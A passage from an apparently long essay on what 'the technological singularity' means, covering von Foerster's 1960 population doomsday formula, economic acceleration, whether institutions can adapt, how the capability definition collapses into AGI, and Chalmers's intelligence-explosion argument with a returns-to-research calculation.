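Ordinary exponential growth can also outpace adaptation, depending on how you measure adaptation. Say technology starts at 1 unit and grows 2% a year, doubling every 35 years. If institutions can absorb one doubling every ten years, it will never outpace them. But if they can absorb only a fixed *amount* of change, such as 0.05 units a year, it will outpace them in about year 46, because 2% growth adds a larger amount each year. Two people who measure adaptation differently could therefore agree on how fast technology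 will grow and still disagree about whether a singularity is coming.

The dates also depend heavily on the growth law. In the general form that Sandberg discusses, growth is proportional to the current level raised to some power. A power of 1 gives exponential growth, and any higher power reaches infinity in a finite time. Changing the power in the worked example from 2 to 1.1 moves the infinity from year 50 to year 500. Sandberg observes that economists usually choose equations that rule out such growth because they consider infinite knowledge in finite time impossible. He thinks they are too quick to do so, since a formula can describe growth accurately for a long time before a factor it omits becomes dominant.

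### The singularity of 13 November 2026

That is roughly what happened to the best-known hyperbolic formula. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Mora and Amiot, published *Doomsday* in *Science*. They calculated that if the human population kept growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026.

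Crowding slows the growth of most populations. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they compete for food and space, and then their numbers level off. Von Foerster and colleagues suggested that people might be different because they can communicate and cooperate. A large human population could act almost like a single player in a game against nature, and every extra person might make it a better player. They therefore assumed that the growth rate rises with population.

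To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

If the power were exactly 1, this would be the same kind of curve as x = 50/(50 − t). At any date, the next doubling takes about half the time left before the curve reaches infinity. The curve typically differed from historical estimates by about 7%. By the paper's calculation, Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the date of the infinity to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. Extended backward, the curve places the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

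Von Foerster and his coauthors called the date "doomsday" and also a "singularity", meaning the point at which their formula broke down. This was two years after Ulam's memoir of von Neumann. The margin of error was five and a half years either way, so nobody should have taken the exact day seriously. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who says that von Foerster picked the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday. The date drew publicity, and the historian MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, writes that the paper became something of a sensation, with coverage in newspapers and magazines around the world.

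The table compares the formula's mid-year values with the actual population. The actual figure for 1960 is World Bank data from FRED's *Population, Total for World*. The 1999 figure is from Worldometer's *World Population*, which dates the six-billion mark to that year, and the 2025 figure is from StatisticsTimes' *world population* (2025).

| Year | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
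| 2000 | 7.0 billion | Just over 6 billion |
| 2025 | 131 billion | 8.2 billion |

The formula tracked world population well for a generation, and MacEachern told Newsweek that its accuracy began to falter only around 1993. But growth had stopped accelerating thirty years earlier. According to *Global population growth peaked six decades ago* (Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), the growth rate peaked in 1963 at more than 2% a year and was below 1% by 2020. Under the formula, the rate should have kept rising, from about 1.5% in 1960 to 3% in 1993 and more than 70% by the middle of 2025. Actual growth in the early 1960s was somewhat faster than the formula required, which helped to hide the slowdown. Anyone who watched only the total population would have thought the singularity was on schedule decades after growth stopped accelerating. Doubling time is therefore a much better measure than population size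 for testing a claim about acceleration.

Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and a little over two by 2023. In the usual pattern, which demographers call the demographic transition, medicine, sanitation and better food first bring death rates down, so the population grows quickly, and birth rates fall later. The UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) uses this framework and gives an 80% probability that the world's population will peak this century.

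A growth model by the economist Michael Kremer, which Sandberg reviews, helps explain what went wrong with the formula. In the model, more people produce more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and all the extra food supports more people, because income per person stays at subsistence level. This loop produces hyperbolic growth. In reality the last step failed, because families didn't turn all of the gains into more children as they became richer. Better technology therefore raised incomes instead of making the population grow ever faster.

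Cohen told Newsweek that von Foerster "didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children". This is true of the formula but a little unfair to the paper. In its closing pages, von Foerster and colleagues proposed a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to slightly more than two children per family, and they expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, notes that the birth rate has since roughly halved. This happened without a global control mechanism.

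Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, argues in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that the whole prediction was tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster was a founder of cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. According to Rocha, he wanted to show that you can't predict such systems by extending past data, because they adapt. He also wanted people to act on population growth before the planet's limits curbed it. A recollection of private conversations is not the strongest evidence, but it fits the ending of von Foerster's paper well.

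The population singularity had a date, a formula and a long record of data, and it didn't involve AI. It also shows that "too fast to adapt" is ambiguous. It was prevented because people slowed the growth, not because institutions learned to absorb a doubling every six months. Slowing change is also a way of adapting to it, and perhaps the more important one. Someone who predicts an acceleration singularity therefore has to argue both that people couldn't keep up with the change and that they couldn't, or wouldn't, slow it down.

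### Looking for acceleration in the economy

Most people who expect an acceleration singularity would look for it in economic growth rather than in population. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) reports rough historical estimates by Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 debate about Vinge's ideas. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years in the Old Stone Age and about every 900 years after the invention of farming. Since the Industrial Revolution, it has doubled about every fifteen years.

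In this account, growth accelerated in two large jumps, with steadier growth between them, and neither jump involved AI. The second could fairly be called an acceleration singularity by Erden's lifespan yardstick. A person can live through several doublings of an economy that doubles every fifteen years, but wouldn't notice the growth of one that takes 900 years to double. Factory towns, railways and mass schooling transformed ordinary life within two or three generations. Institutions struggled badly at first but mostly caught up.

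In 2015 another economist, William Nordhaus, treated the singularity as a large acceleration of economic growth and looked in the data for early signs of a further jump. If information technology were about to take over the economy, for example, productivity growth should be speeding up, and a rising share of income should be going to the owners of machines rather than to workers. Kendiukhov writes that the results tended to show that the singularity was not near.

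Kendiukhov objects that Nordhaus didn't distinguish between growth that reaches infinity on some date and growth that never does. The distinction hardly matters for the acceleration definition, since institutions can fall behind under either kind of growth. A better objection is that such tests rely on past data. In the worked example, the data for the first thirty years would show growth rising from 2% to 5% a year, which is unusual but far from catastrophic, yet institutions would already be at their limit.

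Newer figures don't show even that much. World output has continued to grow by roughly 3% a year, doubling about every 23 years, which is slower than Hanson's estimate for the industrial era as a whole. US productivity growth in 2024 was clearly better than its weak average in the 2010s, but no better than during the internet boom around 2000. Evaluators have now measured a speed-up inside AI research, but it need not appear in these totals for some time, because one industry can accelerate a great deal before the whole economy does.

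Output is also an imperfect measure of how much people have to adapt to. China's economy doubled roughly every seven or eight years for three decades after 1980. Its schools, cities and companies changed enormously but kept working, helped by the fact that China was largely adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, which is easier to plan for than something new. Conversely, a cheap way to forge video evidence would add almost nothing to output but could leave courts unable to trust recordings. Nordhaus's tests are therefore good evidence against an *economic* singularity in the years he studied, but weaker evidence about whether institutions in general were keeping up.

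### Whose adaptation counts?

The worked example unrealistically gave every institution ten years to absorb a doubling. In that example, anyone who needs T years falls behind in year 50 − 2T. The absorption times below are invented, but their order seems plausible.

| Who has to adapt | Years needed to absorb a doubling | Falls behind in |
|---|---|---|
| A legal system | 20 | Year 10 |
| A school system | 10 | Year 30 |
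| A large company | 5 | Year 40 |
| A small software firm | 1 | Year 48 |

Under the acceleration definition, the singularity happens 38 years earlier for judges than for programmers. The two groups could easily disagree about whether it had happened without either being wrong about the facts. Averaging the four wouldn't help much, because they depend on each other. A software firm that can adapt to any new tool in a year still needs courts to enforce its contracts and schools to train its staff.

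This suggests that the claim "people and institutions cannot adapt" is incomplete until it names an institution and describes how it fails. "Medical schools cannot adapt" could mean, for example, that what students learn in their first year is out of date before they qualify. Someone could check that claim, though it is much less dramatic than one about humanity. Defined this way, the singularity would probably be many local events with different dates.

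Hutter raises a version of the same problem. He imagines a society of software minds, the "insiders", running on ever-faster computers, while ordinary biological people are "outsiders". He asks whether the insiders would notice an explosion if everything inside sped up equally, since their working day would contain as much thinking and as many events as before. The outsiders would try to follow by making recordings and studying them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind until they could no longer make sense of what they saw.

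The same process would then be a singularity for one group and ordinary life for the other. Counting only biological humans as people would settle the matter, and most users of the definition presumably intend this. But that is a decision about who matters, and they can't make it by measuring the speed of technology.

### Did "future shock" already qualify?

Alvin Toffler's bestseller *Future Shock* appeared in 1970, thirteen years before Vinge's article in Omni. Toffler used "future shock" to mean the stress and disorientation that people suffer when too much changes in too short a time. He thought it was already happening in rich countries, where people moved house, changed jobs and lost touch with friends more often than their parents had.

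Toffler also tried to measure the second rate, which few later writers on the singularity have done. He drew on work by the psychiatrist Thomas Holmes and colleagues, who assigned points to events such as a bereavement, a marriage or a new job, and found that people who accumulated many points in a short period were more likely to become ill. Toffler concluded that there is a limit to how much change a person can absorb. If he was right, and a large part of the population was past that limit, the acceleration definition seems to have been met by 1970. Von Neumann's 1955 essay would support an even earlier date.

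One could accept this and say that the singularity has been under way for half a century or more. This is consistent, but it gives up most of what makes the idea interesting, because people use the word for a future break. It would also mean that human affairs as we know them can continue after a singularity.

I. J. Good's contemporaries did adapt to personal computers, the internet and smartphones, and to large changes in work and family life. This suggests a better response, which is to distinguish strain from failure to adapt. Many people in 1970 found change exhausting, and some were ill because of it, but schools kept teaching and courts kept deciding cases. The definition requires that people *cannot* adapt, not just that they find it unpleasant or take twenty years to do it.

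The distinction protects the definition from Toffler's example but makes it harder to apply. While events are still going on, it is hard to establish that people cannot adapt, because an institution that is failing to adapt looks very much like one that is adapting slowly. Observers in Manchester in the 1840s could reasonably have concluded that no society would ever cope with industrial cities. People might be able to identify an acceleration singularity only afterwards, and they will not be able to identify it from surveys that report distress about the pace of change, however severe.

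### Could AI speed up adaptation too?

So far, we have assumed that the time needed to absorb a doubling is constant. But if the new technology is AI, the institutions trying to keep up will use some of it. A regulator could use it to draft rules, a school to retrain teachers, and a court to clear its backlog.

In the worked example, suppose that better technology shortens the absorption time in direct proportion, from ten years to 10/x years. Technology still doubles every 25/x years. Since 10/x is always less than 25/x, institutions never fall behind, even though the formula goes to infinity in year 50. This is hyperbolic growth without an acceleration singularity. If the absorption time instead falls only with the square root of x, to 10/√x years, institutions still fall behind, but in year 42 rather than year 30.

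The answer depends on which of the two times falls faster. That isn't obvious, but there are good reasons to expect adaptation to lag. Drafting a law is only a small part of changing one. Voters need time to see how a policy works, children take eighteen years to grow up, and nobody can learn the twenty-year effects of a drug in two. Hutter adds that the human brain has limited capacity, so faster minds could give people information no faster than they can digest it. Connecting brains to computers would not remove this limit. The artificial part could go on growing, but the biological part would matter less and less, until the person was effectively one of the insiders. This is a problem for Kurzweil's hope that people will keep up by merging with their technology, because it is unclear whether the people or the technology would be keeping up.

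On the other hand, adaptation can slow the change itself, as it did with population growth when families had fewer children. AI might help with that, for instance by finding dangerous side effects before a product goes on sale. But having fewer children mostly suited the families who did it, whereas a company or country that slows down its own technology may lose out to a rival that doesn't. Slowing down would therefore probably require an agreement, which institutions tend to be slow to reach.

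The acceleration definition is hardest to apply when institutions keep up by handing their work to AI systems. If AI wrote the regulations, applied them and heard the appeals, the law might keep pace with technology while the people living under it understood less of it every year. The definition mentions both people and institutions, so a strict reader would call this a singularity because the people hadn't adapted, even though nothing had visibly broken down. Others would say that citizens have never understood most of the law, and that they have adapted if their lives go well. The two sides disagree about what adaptation is for, so more data wouldn't settle the question.

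### What the acceleration definition commits a speaker to

Someone who uses the acceleration definition is predicting that some measure of change will outpace some measure of adjustment and stay ahead of it. In the simplest case, a technology's doubling time falls below the time a named institution needs to absorb a doubling. If doubling times stop shrinking, as they did for population in the 1960s, that counts against the prediction, however large the latest total is. The prediction does not require infinite growth or growth along any particular curve.

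The definition leaves the cause open. Von Foerster's formula relied on human cooperation, and Hanson's two jumps came from farming and industry. A future jump could come from biotechnology, cheap energy, or a collection of specialised AI systems that speed up each other's work, such as one for chemistry, one for chip design and one for running factories. None of those systems would need to do most of what a person can do. However, Sandberg finds that extremely rapid growth becomes likely once people can copy minds, as they could with AI, which makes AGI a strong candidate for the cause.

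This definition also leaves open whether machines outthink people. Technology could change too fast for any parliament to keep up while humans remained better thinkers than any machine.

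## Why does defining the singularity as machines that exceed humans turn it into AGI?

The capability definition avoids most of the difficulties of the acceleration definition, because you only have to compare machines with people. But that is also how you would find out whether a system is AGI, which suggests that the two terms mean the same thing:

1. The singularity is the arrival of machines that exceed human capabilities.
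2. AGI is a machine that outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks.
3. A machine exceeds human capabilities if, and only if, it outperforms humans at most cognitive tasks.
4. So the arrival of AGI is the singularity, and the singularity is the arrival of AGI.
5. One observation therefore settles both questions, and the two events have the same date.
6. Nothing in either definition concerns speed, self-improvement or unpredictability, so "the singularity" adds nothing to "the arrival of AGI".

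The remaining lines follow from the first three. Line 3 is easy to miss because people rarely state it. "Exceed human capabilities" doesn't specify which humans, which capabilities or by how much, and the argument works only if the answers are the same as for AGI.

If the argument is correct, "AGI will bring the singularity" means only that the arrival of AGI will bring the arrival of AGI. That is true whatever happens afterwards, so the claim is no longer a prediction.

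The definitions above also make it a contradiction to say "AGI is coming, but the singularity isn't". Yet someone can reasonably expect AGI but no runaway change, and would naturally say this. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), allows that AGI might turn out to be a "normal technology", a phrase it takes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The report uses the phrase for a technology whose effects are no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slow enough for societies to adapt to.

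Suppose one economist expects machines to outperform people at most tasks in 2035, and economic growth to rise from 3% a year to 4%. Another expects the same machines in the same year, but thinks output will then double every month. Under this definition, both economists expect the singularity in 2035, even though they disagree widely about what happens next.

### The collapse in print

*The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019) comes very close to equating the two terms. Its abstract explains the singularity as the possibility of achieving an AGI "that surpasses human intelligence". The next section lists what "singularity" means in different fields, such as black holes in physics and the big bang in cosmology. For technology it gives "the advent of the AGI", without the qualification about surpassing human intelligence.

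They do add two conditions, that the AGI is copied and that the world finds out about it. But they think both are bound to be met, because von Neumann showed how machines can build copies of themselves and nobody could keep an AGI secret, so the only open question is the arrival of AGI. They also write that an AGI would almost certainly improve itself in a loop beyond human control, but they don't use this claim in what they measure.

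They chose nine abilities, including learning, creativity and reasoning, and seven milestones in AI, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997. They assigned each ability a subjective probability, used Bayes' theorem to raise it as relevant milestones were reached, and averaged the nine results to get 83%. They label this figure the mean probability of the singularity in their table of results, but in their conclusions they give it as the chance that AGI will come about.

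The figure is unreliable. Two of the nine abilities, including the initiative to find interesting problems, stayed at 50% throughout. If AGI requires all nine, its probability can't exceed that of the least likely ability, which is at most 50%. If the nine were independent, it would be about 14%. But a better calculation would still have produced one number for both AGI and the singularity, because Lara and colleagues did not distinguish between them.

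Kendiukhov avoids this problem by distinguishing a weak singularity, when machines exceed humans, from a strong one, when machine intelligence becomes infinite. (His "weak" is unrelated to Vinge's "weak superhumanity".) He points out that machines could reach the weak singularity through linear or even slower growth.

His worked example gives the two events different dates. He uses processor speed as a crude measure of machine intelligence, sets today's level at 1 and the human level at 100, and assumes that the machines double every 18 months, or grow about 59% a year. While people do the engineering, growth is exponential:

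time to reach the human level = ln 100 / ln 1.5872 ≈ 10 years

After that, the machines do the engineering, so their growth rate rises with their own intelligence and growth becomes hyperbolic:

further time to reach infinity = 1 / ln 1.5872 ≈ 2.2 years

In Kendiukhov's illustrative numbers, the weak singularity therefore comes in about year 10 and the strong one in about year 12. His model has no separate date for AGI, and adding one would be redundant. By year 10, machines have reached the human level and taken over the engineers' jobs, so the weak singularity is the arrival of AGI.

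The strong singularity is a different event and could come much later. In the example, an engineer who is ten times as intelligent makes AI grow ten times as fast, and the strong singularity comes two years after the weak one. Under Kendiukhov's more general formula, the gap would be about 22 years if the tenfold increase in intelligence raised the growth rate by only 26%. In his logarithmic case, machines would still surpass humans, but the strong singularity would never come. Someone who expects AGI without runaway change can therefore predict a weak singularity and no strong one.

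Lara and colleagues place the singularity at the arrival of AGI, but other writers place it before or after. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes the "singularity moment" as the day when AI systematically outcompetes human intelligence on a wide range of tasks, and says AI would become AGI after that. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) puts AGI first and uses the singularity as an image for the process by which AGI might improve itself into superintelligence.

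### Isn't a machine that exceeds humans a superintelligence?

Many people would reject line 2 of the collapse argument because, in their view, AGI only has to *match* humans, and a machine that exceeds them is a superintelligence.

Many definitions of AGI require only about human-level ability. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks. A definition common in expert surveys, which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes, requires machines that can carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical ...". Genewein and colleagues require far more of superintelligence. It should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

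But "exceeds humans" could refer to almost any point in the huge gap between the median person and ten thousand coordinated experts. A machine slightly better than the median adult at most tasks would outperform most people, yet be nowhere near superintelligence. A machine that equalled the best specialist in every field would exceed every individual who has ever lived, since nobody is the best at everything. Genewein and colleagues say such a machine would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it below their own threshold.

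The objection is therefore correct if the speaker sets the bar at the best experts or at groups of them. But the singularity still isn't a separate idea, because it becomes another name for the arrival of superintelligence. The argument works just as well with "superintelligence" in place of "AGI". The same observation would settle whether each had happened, both would have the same date, and the definition still wouldn't include speed.

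The line between matching and exceeding humans is also blurry in practice, because AI systems are much better at some things than at others. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks already, since current models are. A machine could be far better than people at nine of the ten abilities on Hendrycks and colleagues' test but have a poor long-term memory. It would outperform humans at most cognitive tasks, so on a loose reading of the capability definition, the singularity would have happened. But it wouldn't yet be AGI on their test, which requires all ten abilities. The singularity would then come before AGI, as it does in *When Autonomy Breaks*.

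The objection also assumes that "AGI" still means a machine that matches people, but many people no longer use it that way. jasmi.news' *agi (disambiguation)* quotes a 2011 paper in which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky called AGI the emerging term for "'real' AI", which doesn't imply anything superhuman. Musser reported in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, 2026) that the field's pioneers expected AGI to go on to *become* superintelligence. They saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, which Goertzel told him is "an arbitrary point". Their expectation makes sense only if AGI and superintelligence are different.

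Lately the meanings of "AGI" and "superintelligence" seem to have merged. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call superintelligence, or are asking whether the machine is conscious or has a soul. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) also criticizes writers for often using "AGI", "superintelligence" and Good's "ultraintelligence" interchangeably.

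One likely reason is that AI already meets the weaker definitions. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, observes that today's best systems meet some people's definitions of AGI and fall well short of others'. People who want the word to refer to something still in the future therefore need a stricter definition. Another reason may be that people have spent years reading about AGI as a threat to human survival, and the machines in those warnings were usually far more capable than an average person.

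The objection "that's superintelligence, not AGI" no longer works for anyone who has adopted the newer usage, because they use both terms to mean the same thing.

### Generality and level

Another objection is that "general" and "better than humans" are separate properties. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (AI systems that learn to predict text and underlie today's chatbots) were general but "barely articulate". The "Levels of AGI" scale also separates the two properties, according to Scientific American.

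| | Below human level | Above human level |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A beginner's chess program | A pocket calculator; the Go program AlphaGo |
| **General** | The first large language models | Superintelligence |

If "AGI" refers only to generality, a machine can be AGI without exceeding anybody. Agüera y Arcas holds this view. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. His explanation is that predicting the next word takes a good deal of knowledge about the world as well as grammar, so a machine that masters language gains an open-ended range of other abilities. (People are different. Brain damage can take away someone's language and leave their chess and mathematics intact.)

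Under this definition of AGI, defining the singularity as machines that exceed humans doesn't turn it into AGI. AGI arrived in the early 2020s, and machines that exceed humans in general came later or are still to come. You can also say that AGI arrived without bringing runaway change.

However, most definitions of AGI specify how capable a system must be as well as how broad its abilities must be, and some researchers set the bar higher still. Joscha Bach, another of the AGI pioneers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would learn far better than we do from far less reading, without having to take in the whole internet.

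The capability definition of the singularity also has to require generality, although people seldom say so. Otherwise, the singularity would have happened when a machine first outperformed people at arithmetic. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo and the protein-folding system AlphaFold from superintelligence because they are narrow. Machines that are both general and better than humans belong in the bottom right-hand corner of the table, and so does AGI if its definition requires a machine to outperform people. Separating generality from capability therefore doesn't distinguish the singularity from AGI defined in that way.

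This definition leaves the word "exceed" ambiguous. In *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, Rosenbloom (2023) judged that language models were superhuman only in generality. They could deal with more subjects than any one person, but they were worse than people at rational decision-making and thinking ahead. That judgment applied to the basic models of 2023 and is out of date, but machines could still exceed us in breadth years before they exceed us in depth, so anyone who uses this definition to date the singularity has to say which they mean.

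### What about enhanced people?

Some of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, such as biological improvements to the human mind, don't need AGI. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence also allows for them. As quoted in *AI as IA* (2025), it covers any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains, and it is "noncommittal" about how that intellect is built. *AI as IA* adds that superintelligence in this strict sense entails a form of AGI, but that is true only of artificial superintelligence.

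This objection works against definitions that mention intelligence in general, such as the Singularity Institute's, but not against the one most people now use, which defines the singularity as the arrival of superhuman *machines*.

Even where it succeeds, it shows only that the singularity could happen without AGI. AGI still couldn't arrive without the singularity, because a machine that outperforms humans would still count as a singularity. "AGI will bring the singularity" therefore remains true by definition, and people who expect AGI but no runaway change still can't state their view without contradicting themselves.

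Enhancement makes "human capabilities" harder to define, since people can do more with better tools, like Vinge's test-taker with a PhD and a workstation. If human capabilities include whatever people can do with the latest software, they may be very hard for machines to exceed, because each new machine also makes its users more capable. In the extreme case that Genewein and colleagues describe, people could perform any task at the level of a superintelligence by building one and asking it to do the work.

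They deal with this by fixing the comparison at the technology of 2010. They also consider calling a system superintelligent when it does just as well alone as with the help of a large group of people, but decide against it, partly because it could set the bar much higher. By that standard, a machine might outperform any unaided person for decades, and be AGI by most definitions, before it outperformed people who were using it. "Exceeds humans" would then refer to the point at which we have nothing left to contribute, rather than to AGI or ordinary superintelligence.

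### Didn't Vinge mean more than this?

Readers of Vinge's essay may feel that the argument treats him unfairly, since he plainly expected superhuman minds to transform the world. He wrote that humanity was on the edge of a change comparable to the rise of human life, and that the "precise cause" would be the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. A cause is normally separate from its effect, so superhuman intelligence here brings on the change and isn't the change itself. He later wrote of a "precipitating event" that would probably surprise even the researchers involved, which also suggests that building the machine only starts the singularity.

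The consequences could be part of his definition or predictions about what would follow. One test is what he would have said if superhuman machines had arrived and progress had continued at its usual pace. He would have said that the singularity had not happened if the consequences are part of the definition, or that it had happened and his predictions were wrong if they are not.

The essay supports both answers, because Vinge called superhuman minds the essence of the singularity in one place and the runaway its essence in another. The date he gave doesn't resolve this. He said he would be surprised if "this event" occurred before 2005 or after 2030, but he meant the creation of superhuman intelligence. His 1998 replies to critics suggest that the speed, at least, was a prediction. If all the consequences were predictions, his singularity is the same as superintelligence, not an AGI that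 only matches people, because he wrote that a machine of human ability would come first and something more intelligent "shortly thereafter".

Some writers include the consequences of superhuman intelligence in their definition of the singularity. Rosenbloom requires superhuman intelligence and two further conditions. The superhuman system must create a better system, which creates a better one again, and the percentage improvement must never shrink from one generation to the next. If the first new system is 10% better than its maker, every later one must improve on its own maker by at least 10%. AGI that arrives and then levels off doesn't meet this definition, so the singularity and AGI remain distinct.

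It also gives people something substantial to disagree about. Rosenbloom himself doubts that there is enough room above human intelligence for more than a few such steps. He defines intelligence relative to an ideal, such as always choosing the best action given what one knows, and nothing can do better than the ideal. If people were already halfway to that ideal, a series of 10% improvements would have to stop after seven. Nobody knows how close people are to it, but a sceptic can make this argument and still expect superhuman machines.

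*The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) goes further and defines the singularity as the time at which people build a machine intelligent enough to redesign itself, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and quickly exceeds ours. By this definition, exceeding humans is a result of the singularity, and the machine that starts the process might be below the human level in most respects. Kendiukhov allows for something similar, since an AI might be better than its engineers at designing AI while being less generally intelligent than they are.

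Adding consequences to the definition keeps the singularity distinct from AGI, but it means no longer defining the singularity by capability. Anyone who does this has to accept that the singularity won't have happened on the day machines first exceed humans.

### The morning star and the evening star

One objection is that it may not matter if AGI and the singularity are one event, because two terms can refer to the same thing and still differ in meaning. In the standard example, from the philosopher Gottlob Frege, the morning star is the bright object in the east before sunrise and the evening star is the bright object in the west after sunset, but both are Venus. People had to discover that the morning star is the evening star, so the statement is informative even though both terms refer to the same planet. In the same way, "the arrival of AGI is the singularity" could be both true and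 informative.

We can discover that two descriptions refer to the same thing only if we have different ways of telling that each one applies. People could see the morning star without seeing the evening star, so it took astronomy to establish that they were the same object. But if the singularity is the arrival of machines that exceed humans, and AGI is a machine that outperforms humans, we would check for both in the same way. The terms are then more like "bachelor" and "unmarried man", which are equivalent because of what they mean, so no one has to investigate whether they match.

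"Singularity" still brings to mind black holes and the end of the human era, while "AGI" sounds like an engineering target. This difference makes it more misleading to give the two terms the same meaning, because someone who hears that the singularity has arrived will probably infer an upheaval that the definition doesn't include.

Frege's example of the morning star and the evening star fits the acceleration definition a little better. AGI and an acceleration singularity require different evidence, so learning that they had occurred together would be informative. But one would have caused the other, whereas the morning star and the evening star are the same object, Venus.

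### Which definitions collapse?

In the table, the singularity means the arrival of machines that are generally more capable than humans, whatever the consequences. Whether that is the same thing as AGI depends mostly on how capable a machine has to be to count as AGI.

| Definition of AGI | What the singularity becomes |
|---|---|
| Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | The arrival of AGI, if both terms cover the same work and the same people |
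| Generally smarter than humans (OpenAI's later web page) | The arrival of AGI, almost word for word |
| Can do any cognitive task that a human can (*Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?*) | The arrival of AGI if exceeding each individual is enough; superintelligence if the machine must also beat groups |
| At the median human level on most cognitive tasks (Genewein and colleagues) | A later event, which is superintelligence if the bar is expert groups |
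| At a well-educated adult's level in all ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | A separate event that could come first if exceeding humans at *most* tasks is enough; superintelligence if the bar is expert groups |
| General at any level (Agüera y Arcas) | A later event, because AGI came with the first language models |

You can usually tell which kind of definition someone has in mind by asking whether a machine exactly as good as an average person at every cognitive task would be AGI. If they say no, because AGI has to be better than that, their AGI and their capability singularity are probably the same event. If they say yes, the two are different, and you can then ask how far a machine would have to surpass an average person to count as the singularity.

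## Would AGI be enough to cause runaway acceleration?

If AGI and the singularity have separate definitions, "AGI will bring the singularity" is a factual claim that could be false. For it to be true, roughly human-level machines would have to speed up AI research, that research would have to keep accelerating instead of settling at a new pace, and the rest of technology would have to speed up too. People disagree most about whether the research would keep accelerating.

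### Chalmers's version of Good's argument

Good made his case for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers broke it into premises that people can accept or reject one at a time. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, began with three levels of machine intelligence:

| Chalmers's term | How intelligent the machine is |
|---|---|
| AI | At least as intelligent as an average human |
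| AI+ | More intelligent than the most intelligent human |
| AI++ | As far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse, or further |

His "AI" is close to AGI, and his "AI++" is superintelligence. The argument then runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

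Each premise assumes that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build other intelligent systems. A nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest could stop them.

Chalmers calls the step from AI+ to AI++ "the key claim" and supports it with Good's reasoning. Humans designed the first AI+, and it is better than they are at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine more intelligent than itself, and each of its successors could do the same.

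This reasoning shows that each machine could improve on the last, but not by how much. If each gain were half the previous one, the reasoning would still hold, but the machines would never get near AI++. Chalmers saw this gap and, later in the paper, filled it by assuming that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The third premise depends on that assumption, which nobody can establish by analyzing the meaning of "intelligence".

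The second premise also matters a great deal if you start from AGI. A machine with the abilities of an average adult could not do the work of a leading AI researcher. Its owners could copy it and run it fast, but even a thousand average adults could not do the work of one good research group. Chalmers thought the step from AI to AI+ was natural, given how computer technology usually advances.

He uses "soon after" to mean within decades, although he thinks "within years" would also be reasonable. Someone could accept every premise and expect AGI in 2030, AI+ in 2050 and AI++ in 2070. The conclusion is about the level of intelligence machines will reach, and it doesn't imply that anything will change too fast for people to adapt.

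The speed comes from what Chalmers calls the "speed explosion". Suppose that computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and that human-level AIs take over the design. After two years the AIs run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, and that physics would stop both before infinity. The argument's weak point is its assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

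### When does the loop run away?

Research usually gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Returns to research, or r, measures how much harder. It is the number of times AI capability doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once:

capability ∝ (cumulative research effort)^r

Now suppose that AI does all the research, so that the amount of work done each month is proportional to AI's capability. Doubling capability requires multiplying cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), which means that each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the AI workforce is also twice as capable by then. Each doubling therefore takes this many times as long as the last:

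2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^((1−r)/r)

If the first doubling takes six months and r is 1.2, the second needs 1.78 times as much work. A workforce twice as capable finishes it in 0.89 times as long, or a little over five months. Each later doubling time shrinks by the same factor, so the total is 6/(1 − 0.89), or about 55 months. The formula therefore reaches infinity after about 4.6 years, which is hyperbolic growth.

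If r is 0.7, the second doubling needs 2.69 times as much work. The same workforce takes 1.35 times as long, or about eight months, and the tenth doubling takes more than seven years. AI still improves itself, but progress slows down.

| Doublings completed | Time if r = 0.7 | Time if r = 1 | Time if r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
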